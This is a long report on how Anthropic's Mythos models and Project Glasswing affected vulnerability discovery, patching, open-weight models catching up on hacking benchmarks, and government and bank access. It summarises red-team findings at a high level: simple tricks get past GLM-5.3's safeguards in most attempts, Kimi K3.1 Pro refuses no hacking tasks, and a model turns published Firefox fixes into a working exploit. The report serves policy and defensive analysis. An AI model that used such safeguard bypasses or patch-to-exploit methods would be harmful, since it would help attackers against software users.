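The figures also don't rule out a real change in either direction, because exploited flaws are rare. The data fit anything from a fall of two thirds to a rise of almost 40 per cent in the number of flaws exploited within three months at the Glasswing firms, relative to the 26 large firms. The comparison with Chinese products rests on even fewer cases, since only eight of their flaws were exploited within three months of publication, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms. Attacks on Chinese products also come to light late, a median of 175 days after publication, because many involve home routers and cameras that few people monitor.

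Any benefit may take longer to appear. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so a fix Microsoft made in May might not prevent an attack until 2027. Meanwhile, the number of flaws in Glasswing firms' products that had publicly available exploit code rose by roughly two thirds. Security researchers write much of this code to demonstrate the flaws, but attackers can use it too.

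VulnCheck separately found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it could attribute to Anthropic by November. It took this as a sign that the danger of Mythos had been exaggerated, but successful defence would produce the same low number, because if a maintainer patches a flaw before any attacker discovers it, the flaw never appears in a catalogue of attacks.

### Outside researchers moved to other code

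Some of the benefit seems to have reached firms without Mythos through outside researchers who did not have it either. Mosk followed the outside researchers and teams credited with a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in that code, relative to researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They were as likely as before to report a flaw in any given month, so they had changed where they searched rather than given up.

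The percentages represent small numbers of flaws. For the 981 researchers who had done more than half of their work on Glasswing firms' code, the decline comes to about one flaw every two years. Their reports on that code had already been gradually declining during 2025, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

Outsiders' reports to the Glasswing firms tripled, from 18 to 54 published flaws per firm each month, and most of the increase came from people who had not been credited with a flaw in 2024. Better public AI models may have attracted these newcomers, though Mosk does not test this. The experienced researchers who moved elsewhere gave other companies some extra protection, but they choose their own targets, so a company that pays no bounties, or whose software outsiders cannot obtain, would have gained little.

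### What public records leave out

Each published flaw represents a repair to one product, usually to its newest version. The number of published flaws doesn't measure how many remain in the product or how many customers have installed the patch. A company that publishes 600 flaws a month may have become much safer, or it may have had many more flaws to repair.

The increase also goes far beyond the companies with early access. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, counted the flaws rated high or critical that 21 major software and hardware organisations published each month. There were about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a record of about 490 for any month before Mythos Preview. The 21 include Microsoft and Google but also Samsung, SAP, Adobe and Mozilla, so it is impossible to tell from these totals who gained from early access. Epoch AI adds that greater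 interest in finding bugs may explain part of the rise.

The total number of CVEs has surged in the same way. VulnCheck counted 93,450 published in 2026 by 9 November. Mosk's totals average about 3,800 a month from January 2024 to March 2026 and about 10,500 a month from April to October. Roughly four fifths of this increase was in the products of organisations other than the 13 Glasswing firms. Some of those other organisations also had Mythos, but most software makers did not, and they or the researchers who study their products evidently found other ways to search for vulnerabilities faster.

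Anthropic's own counts are much larger than the public ones. In May the company reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. By October the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That is more than the number of CVEs that had been published worldwide that year.

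Both sets of figures can be right, because some flaws are waiting for a patch and many will never get a CVE, which normally describes a flaw in a product that other people use. A bank that repairs its own payment software has little reason to publish the flaw. Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), but in Mosk's data the company published only about three flaws per month after the launch.

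The evidence has a serious gap, especially for banks and infrastructure operators. They mainly want to use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, and those repairs leave no public trace. Vulnerability databases also wouldn't record other uses. For example, Anthropic reported that one partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. A study based on CVEs might find no effect at JPMorganChase even if the bank had repaired thousands of flaws.

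Outsiders mostly have to take the private figures on trust. Schneier objected in June that Anthropic was withholding the details behind its claims, and thought there was "something fishy" in the data. For open-source findings, Anthropic now publishes a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each finding before its details are public. Anyone can check the published details against the fingerprint, which prevents the company from rewriting a finding afterwards. Nothing similar exists for what the partners find in their own code.

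### Is finding or fixing now the limit?

Anthropic has argued since May that finding flaws is no longer the hard part, and that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch them. Security specialists quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* agreed in October. The evidence for this is strong in open-source software but mixed in large companies.

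For open-source software, Poireault (2026) breaks down the figures from VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's ledger in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger held 5,276 findings on 2 November. Maintainers had fixed 217, Anthropic had reported another 4,866 that remained unfixed, and it had yet to report 193. VulnCheck had counted 202 fixes in September, so the total rose by only 15 in about two months, while Anthropic's models produced nearly 12,000 new findings.

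Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. It chose the harshest comparison by measuring fixes against every candidate vulnerability, including unchecked ones. Anthropic's higher figure of 629 patches includes repairs by maintainers who never replied to its report.

Even on Anthropic's more favourable count, the queue is growing quickly. Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws by 22 May and 5,087 by 2 November, or about 150 new reports a week. Even if maintainers released all 629 known patches in that period, they averaged only about 27 a week. And even if all those patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, more than 900 of those flaws still had no known patch by 2 November. Some reports were duplicates or false alarms that needed no patch, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs, but neither seems likely to close a gap this large.

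Much of the work is sorting reports rather than writing patches. In May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos, but hours of checking left only one low-severity flaw. Since 26 October, the project has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be public because it could no longer handle what it called an "avalanche" of private ones. This saves the maintainers time, but attackers can also read the reports.

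Large companies have coped better, at least with the flaws that outsiders can see. Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers and tracks how long each maker takes to release a patch. The Glasswing firms were no slower to release patches after the launch, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent relative to other companies. Groups that package Linux for users, such as Debian and Red Hat, still shipped fixes for flaws in the Glasswing firms' software in a median of one day.

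Both measures cover only flaws that someone has fixed and published, so they miss a flaw that has waited four months at Microsoft for a fix. There are signs of such backlogs. The 13 firms published about 470 extra flaws a month, while Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by late May. Even if all of the roughly 4,000 serious flaws that Epoch AI counted in June and July had come from that list, more than half of the list would have remained. Many of the remaining flaws may be in private systems, which companies can repair without telling anyone, so the size of the backlog is unknown.

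A company with paid engineers can also expand its capacity to patch software. One Palo Alto Networks release in May contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its monthly patch totals to keep growing. Anthropic said in June that many partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and catch mistakes before releasing new software. Volunteer projects can use AI models for this too, but someone still has to read each report and decide whether the repair is safe.

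Most open-source projects, and probably some of the large firms with early access, are therefore limited by how many flaws they can fix. A water company or a ministry whose software nobody has searched with a strong model still has to find its flaws first. Once it gets access, it will need people to repair what the model finds, and a small organisation may have few of them.

Maintainers will soon be under more pressure to fix flaws quickly. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027, compared with the usual 90 days. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers will soon be able to find the same flaws themselves. But unless projects get more help with repairs, some flaws could become public before there is a patch.

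## How long does the head start last?

In June 2026 Claude Mythos 5 was one of the most capable hacking models in the world, and Anthropic decided who could use it. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 8 December 2026, reports that it does about as well as Mythos 5 in simulated attacks on company networks. Mythos 5 users' lead in this kind of work therefore lasted about five months.

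American developers already had a new lead by then. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described how two OpenAI models broke into a network that Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have failed to breach.

One way to measure such a gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same test at one date, and another is the number of months until others match a given score. Suppose the leader scores 60 in April and a rival scores 30. If the rival reaches 60 in September, the April lead lasted five months, even if the leader has reached 90 by then and is still 30 points ahead. The head start is the gap in months, because that is how long defenders have before attackers can get an equal tool.

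### The tests of December 2026

In AISI tests reported in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026), Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro attacked three simulated networks using the same hacking tools. The first network, Doing Life, resembles a small company's, with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside it and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi completed them all in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no password and can reach only a website with a deliberate flaw. Kimi completed this version in 1 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 never got past step 21. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42.

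Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the models may still differ even though the test found no clear difference. The networks also had no defenders watching for intruders, and AISI did not test how well the models write exploits, the skill in which Mythos Preview stood out most in the spring.

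Zero Energy, the third network, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro each failed in 12 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had turned off the OpenAI models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary customers would not get the same results.

### The scores of spring and summer

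When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April, existing tests were too easy to show how far ahead it was. Epoch AI pointed out that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many of these tests, which hid a large difference in the models' ability to write exploits. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University then published a harder test, ExploitBench.

ExploitBench measures how well a model exploits known software flaws, not how well it finds new ones. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 points per flaw. The easiest points are for reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, followed by points for reading and changing the program's memory at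 will, and finally for running any code the attacker chooses.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran ExploitBench on several models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the percentage of available points each model earned. The score for Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from a joint British and American test published on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

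| Model | Launched in 2026 | Who could use it | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Organisations Anthropic chose | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Public, with safeguards | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | Public, with safeguards | 38.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Anyone, after the release of its weights | about 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | Anyone | 21.4 |

These averages understate the difference for an attacker, who usually needs to reach the last step, running their own code. Kimi K3 earned about a third of the points but never reached that step, while the leading US models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 was also further behind Mythos Preview at this step than in its overall score. In the original ExploitBench results, which The Decoder reported, Mythos Preview reached the last step for 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 for two.

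The size of the gap also depends on the test. On ExploitGym, another academic benchmark, Mosk notes that Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120, a much smaller gap. Scores on the same test also vary with who runs it. OpenAI's ExploitBench table, quoted in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, puts Mythos Preview at 74.2, not 57.2. GLM-5.2 scored 24 in the joint test, so Kimi K3's real advantage over it is closer to 8 points than the 11 in the table.

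Comparing models at the same date gives a larger gap than the table shows, because the US models had improved since April. The best US models in the July test averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 was about 44 points behind them.

AISI's main test in the spring was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model had finished before April, when Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 later that month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded from these results that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

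By July the two best US models finished The Last Ones in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 finished once and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. An open-weight model could therefore take over a small, weakly defended network about three months after any model first did so, but much less reliably. Like Zero Energy and Doing Life, The Last Ones has no active defenders.

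### How many months behind?

In July AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, then looked for the earlier closed model with the most similar results. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

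On the longer network attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gave this comparison less weight because it tested the models on fewer networks than short tasks. Open-weight models had been six to ten months behind for most of 2025, so the lag had shortened.

Both Chinese models were compared with American models from before Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce April's big jump as quickly. The December result is a partial answer. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

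Other measures give a slightly longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index that combines many tests and found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 launched in August, so the comparison is with the closed models of January or February, before the public had heard of Mythos Preview.

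The lag seems shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. Claude Fable 5, the public model based on Mythos 5, scored lower. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 real projects, some of them about 40 years old, but the model did less well on other security tests. Finding flaws is the more important skill for a company that wants to fix its own code.

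Z.ai made this progress without a new base model. *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the model, attributes all of the improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and reports that exploitation scores more than doubled. Part of that training was practice on hacking tasks. In June, an American executive argued in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacked the chips and data to build a competitive frontier model. A chip shortage may still slow the next large base model, but it did not stop Z.ai from improving an existing one within two months.

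### What customers could actually use

The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure the most each model could do. Mythos Preview's score is therefore a fair guide to the capability its chosen users had, but GPT-5.5's score overstates what ordinary customers had, because the public version refuses to write exploits.

The Chinese models were much less restrictive. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to work on an exploit when the request wasn't framed as malicious. A Stuttgart engineering firm without special permission might therefore have got more help with an exploit from GLM-5.2 than from GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high.

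Attackers benefit from this too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple tricks to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but AISI had a similar result with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of its tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had said it removed hacking data before releasing the weights.

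### Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models in Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027) and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Much of this happened sooner than predicted.

OpenAI was already close to Anthropic before Anthropic made the forecast. Three weeks after the forecast, OpenAI released an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber, which beat Mythos 5 on important benchmarks, according to Axios. In OpenAI's ExploitBench table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 73.5, almost level with Mythos Preview.

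Z.ai followed in August. It delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen the safeguards and gave selected security partners access first. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". That was less than four months after Anthropic's forecast and less than six after the launch of Glasswing. They based this claim on GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits without help, but the model still appeared somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview overall on Barry's index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, is a clearer case because it matched the newer Mythos 5, at least in network attacks.

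Three companies had therefore reached or come close to Mythos's level by the start of the forecast period, and two of them had released their models' weights. Google is probably a fourth, since it thought Gemini 4 Carbon capable enough to give to security teams first. Anthropic correctly predicted that other companies would catch up, but the first ones did so sooner than it expected. Three or four companies are not yet "many", but the forecast period runs until June.

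### Can a few months matter?

A head start of a few months helps defenders most if they fix flaws before it ends. Suppose attackers get a similar model in September. A company that finds a flaw in April and ships the patch in June has removed the flaw by then. If the patch is still in a queue in September, the company has gained much less.

Publishing a fix can also immediately end the head start on that flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. Using about $1,000 of computing power, the model identified the flaws and built an attack that could read files on a victim's computer as soon as the victim opened a web page. The attack worked against six recent versions of Firefox.

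### Always ahead, or ahead once?

In the simple model of the race between defenders and attackers, defenders lost about 8 flaws in 100 because of a single six-month delay. The model included only one delay, but Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 after two months and had Mythos 5.1 by October. If others take four to seven months to catch up with each model and a new one arrives every two to four months, the chosen firms will always have at least one model that outsiders cannot match. The same firms may also keep getting access first, as the existing Glasswing members did when Anthropic moved them to its least restricted level in October.

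A permanent lead in tools gives a permanent lead in security only if each new model finds important flaws that the previous one missed. Some evidence suggests that this happens. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 when Mythos Preview found another 271 flaws. GPT-6 Astra also found ways into Zero Energy that Mythos 5 had missed. But Mythos Preview was an unusually large improvement, and Mozilla put more people on the work at the same time.

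One argument that latecomers can catch up is that many of the flaws are old. Once someone has removed a 27-year-old mistake from a program, no later model can find it there again. Latecomers can also skip a generation of models. The security teams that Anthropic admitted in October started with Mythos 5.1, so they could look for the flaws Mythos Preview would have found and the newer ones in a single search.

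The search may also be cheaper for them. AISI calculated that a task that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2 at the developers' advertised prices. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a way to give open-source developers and smaller security teams tools that a few closed-model companies would otherwise control. Chinese firms, which Anthropic will not serve, can use it to search their own products, and other countries could also use open weights as a fallback.

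A small calculation shows how much depends on what the new models find. Take two firms with identical old software, and suppose that each finds and repairs 20 per cent of the remaining findable flaws every month. The first model makes 100 flaws findable. A new model arrives every six months, and the late firm always gets it five months after the early firm. These numbers are invented. After two years, just before the fifth model arrives, the firms would have this many findable flaws left:

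| What each new model adds | Early firm | Late firm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new flaws | fewer than 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| Half as many new flaws as the model before | 6 | 19 | 13 |
| 100 new flaws every time | 35 | 108 | 73 |

The delay is five months in every row, but the late firm ends up either almost level with the early firm or far behind it. Attackers may get an equally capable model at the same time as the late firm. By then, the early firm would have repaired 67 of the 100 flaws that the model made it possible to find, and the late firm would have repaired none.

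The calculation leaves out new code. Glasswing members can use Mythos Preview to catch mistakes before they release software. A firm without such a model keeps shipping mistakes of this kind while it waits, so it has more to fix when it gets access. This favours the early firms even if new models find no more flaws in old code.

The most direct way to tell the two cases apart would be to search the same code with each new model, on the same budget, changing the code only to repair the flaws the last model found. If the number of serious flaws found falls sharply each time, old flaws are running out and latecomers can catch up. If each model finds about as many as the one before, the chosen firms get a new advantage with every release. It would also help to record how old the flaws are, since repeatedly finding 20-year-old flaws would show that earlier searches had missed a lot.

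The security teams admitted late, in October, offer another test. If they publish a burst of flaws in their own products and their totals then fall to the level of the early members, they have probably caught up. The early members' totals do not yet show how long the head start lasts. Google and Microsoft were still publishing many more flaws in the summer than in the spring, which could reflect either new discoveries or a backlog from the first search.

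Evidence from attacks matters most but takes the longest to arrive. Attackers have been able to download GLM-5.3 since the summer and Kimi K3.1 Pro since November. If repeated early access protects the chosen firms, attackers should find fewer new flaws in their products during 2027 than in similar products from firms that had to wait, and this difference should reappear each time an open-weight model catches up. AISI expects the next test soon because it thinks open-weight models are likely to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

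## Which governments and banks outside the United States got access, and when?

The British government tested Claude Mythos Preview within about a week of its launch on 7 April 2026. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until about September for a Mythos model, and Britain's largest banks still had no date for getting one in mid-July. Even in the United States, the Federal Reserve was still asking for the model in July.

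News reports use the word "access" for several different arrangements. A testing institute runs the model against practice networks to learn how dangerous it is, which repairs nothing by itself. A bank that runs the model on its own systems gets a list of its own flaws to fix. A bank that gets only a warning may install patches faster, but it has to look for its own flaws with weaker tools. These are the main cases with a public date:

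| Organisation | What it had | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview, for testing | By 14 April |
| Canadian banks and insurers | A warning from their regulator | 29 April |
| Nine major British banks | An offer of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | About 1 June |
| A few banks in Britain, mainly arms of US banks | Mythos | By mid-July |
| Large British banks | No date for getting Mythos | Mid-July |
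| US Federal Reserve | No Mythos, despite asking | 15 July |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, for testing | Confirmed 10 September |
| NATO | Membership of Project Glasswing | By 10 September |

### Britain's early tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) must have received Mythos Preview before its launch or within days of it, because *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) linked to AISI's results for the model on 14 April. AISI had been testing the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, so it already had practice networks when Mythos Preview appeared.

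*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model completely took over The Last Ones, a simulated company network, three times. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI also set short exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises; before April 2025, no model could solve any of them. It failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

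A month later, AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

These tests gave Britain early knowledge, but they do not show that Britain's own systems became safer. AISI describes attacks on simulated networks and does not mention searching the software of any ministry or hospital. It also published the results, so officials in any country could read them. It advised organisations to install updates regularly, control who can log in and keep full records of activity, none of which requires Mythos.

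Britain got access early, but in September its AISI did not have the later model Mythos 5.1, according to an unnamed insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

### ENISA's wait

The EU had no similar role at the launch. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an April analysis by the law firm CMS, describes the EU as largely left out of the discussions. It was unclear at the time whether even the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises large AI models, had access.

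In early May, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA representatives, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the AI Office had held talks with Anthropic but had not gained access. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the discussions for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access to the company's newest model and said OpenAI was also contacting member states.

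Anthropic made its own offer after meeting Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May. ENISA would join Project Glasswing and become the first EU agency with access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that an ENISA official had confirmed the agency had no active access yet, and that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. The two sides were still negotiating the terms, Pisonero Hernández wrote in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

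In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. The order directly affected the offer to ENISA, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*.

Accounts differ on what ENISA lost. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that ENISA was cut off, while some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to Mythos Preview. But the Commission said on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Commission was directly involved, and its statement fits what the ENISA official said in early June. ENISA therefore probably had no working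 access yet and lost only the prospect of it for a while.

About 15 weeks passed between the San Francisco meeting and 10 September, when the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The US government's order can explain at most three weeks of this, because Anthropic released Mythos 5 around 9 June and the government lifted the order on 30 June. Mythos 5 then returned only for approved US organisations, but Anthropic had begun supplying it abroad by mid-July, about eight weeks before the Commission's confirmation. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, attributes much of the delay to months of argument about the nature and scope of ENISA's access. Anthropic was also still coordinating its foreign expansion with the US government, which may have influenced the timing in those eight weeks.

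The terms allow ENISA to use Mythos 5 only for defence, and as of September they did not cover Mythos 5.1. When ENISA started using Mythos 5, attackers could already download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with similar abilities to Mythos Preview.

However, ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). GPT-6 Astra later outperformed Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests, so the EU's position by September was better than the long dispute over Mythos suggests.

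Some Europeans also doubted that the wait was so harmful. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, argued at a parliamentary hearing on 6 May that companies were already patching their own flaws successfully with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, warned against neglecting the basics of cybersecurity. By one industry count, six of the 27 member states had not yet put the EU's main cybersecurity directive into national law. Published flaws rose at firms not named as Glasswing partners, such as Oracle, which gives de Vries some support, although a few of those firms may have had access to Mythos without saying so.

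The Commission published an action plan on AI and cybersecurity on 7 July, during the talks. The plan consisted mostly of recommendations and relied on negotiated access to US models, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). The Commission and ENISA are also working on a blueprint for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform planned for the end of 2026.

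### Could EU law have forced Anthropic to give access?

Before 2 August 2026, the European Commission had no power under the EU's AI Act to force Anthropic to give it access. Until then, the AI Office could only deal with developers informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Anthropic also did not need the EU's approval for its release plan, because the Act does not require general-purpose models to be authorised before they go on the market. In April, Tech Policy Press called this a regulatory gap.

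Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model in order to evaluate it. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, which reproduces the law, it can do so to check whether a developer is obeying the Act, if the information already supplied is not enough, or to investigate risks that the most capable models pose to the EU as a whole. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to CMS.

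The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code, the computers it runs on and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Glasswing members get far less access, since they can only send requests to the model.

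But the access must serve the evaluation. Article 92 does not give a hospital in Lyon or a bank in Milan the right to search its own software with Mythos, or give ENISA the right to do so for them. At most, the Commission could have used it to get the same chance to test the model that Britain had in April.

CMS also doubted in April that the Act covered Mythos at all. The Act applies to models on the EU market and to some cases where people in the EU use a system's output, and Anthropic was not selling Mythos Preview in the EU. The Act more likely covers Mythos 5, because the Commission could argue that Mythos 5 is already on the market wherever Anthropic sells its restricted version, Fable 5.

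The new European power would not have solved the problem in June even if it had started earlier, because Anthropic would have faced a European demand for access and an American order forbidding it at the same time. Europe could have fined Anthropic for refusing, but complying would still have been illegal in the United States.

It is hard to tell whether the approaching deadline put pressure on Anthropic. In May a Commission spokesperson said that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed", and ENISA got access within six weeks of the date they began. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before that date, and the Commission attributed the result to constructive collaboration and did not mention a formal demand.

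### Banks received warnings before they received the model

In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the chief executives of the largest US banks to warn them about Mythos Preview. JPMorganChase already had access to the model as a launch partner.

On 16 April Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said that UK financial institutions would have Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that on 22 April an industry group convened by the Bank of England discussed the new models and declared its own sector "prepared". The meeting did not give anyone access.

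As of 29 May, British banks still did not have the model. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis but that access was "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026). Bailey said this before the June order, so if he was right, the US government was already delaying access for an ally's banks when no public rule required it.

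OpenAI also offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to nine major British banks around 1 June, Kleinman reports in *UK banks blocked from cyber AI tool Mythos get offer*. Kleinman attributes the block to Anthropic, whereas Bailey attributed it mainly to Washington. The offer was only a partial substitute for Mythos because, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from the public GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing fewer requests.

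By mid-July, only a very small number of banks in Britain had Mythos, mainly the UK operations of US lenders, according to a British government adviser named Rees in a news report carried by Euronext. A week earlier, the head of one of Britain's largest banks had said that the big British lenders had no timeline for getting it. Two banks in London could therefore have had different tools, apparently because only one had an American parent. In a speech on 14 July, Bailey again called for a more cooperative approach from the United States.

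On 29 April, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, emailed a warning to their technology, security and risk chiefs. It named Claude Mythos as an example of models that "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". Stanciuc (2026), in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, writes that the email became public only in July, after Reuters requested it under Canada's access-to-information law. Officials had blacked out parts of it, so some of OSFI's advice remains secret. The email shows that Canadian banks knew about the danger three weeks after the launch, but it doesn't show that any of them had the model.

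The European Central Bank, which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, went further and told banks to fix technical weaknesses faster. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) noted on 29 May that US regulators had set no formal expectations. Eurozone banks therefore faced a firmer demand than American banks. Those without Mythos could still install other companies' patches faster, but they had weaker tools for finding flaws in their own programs.

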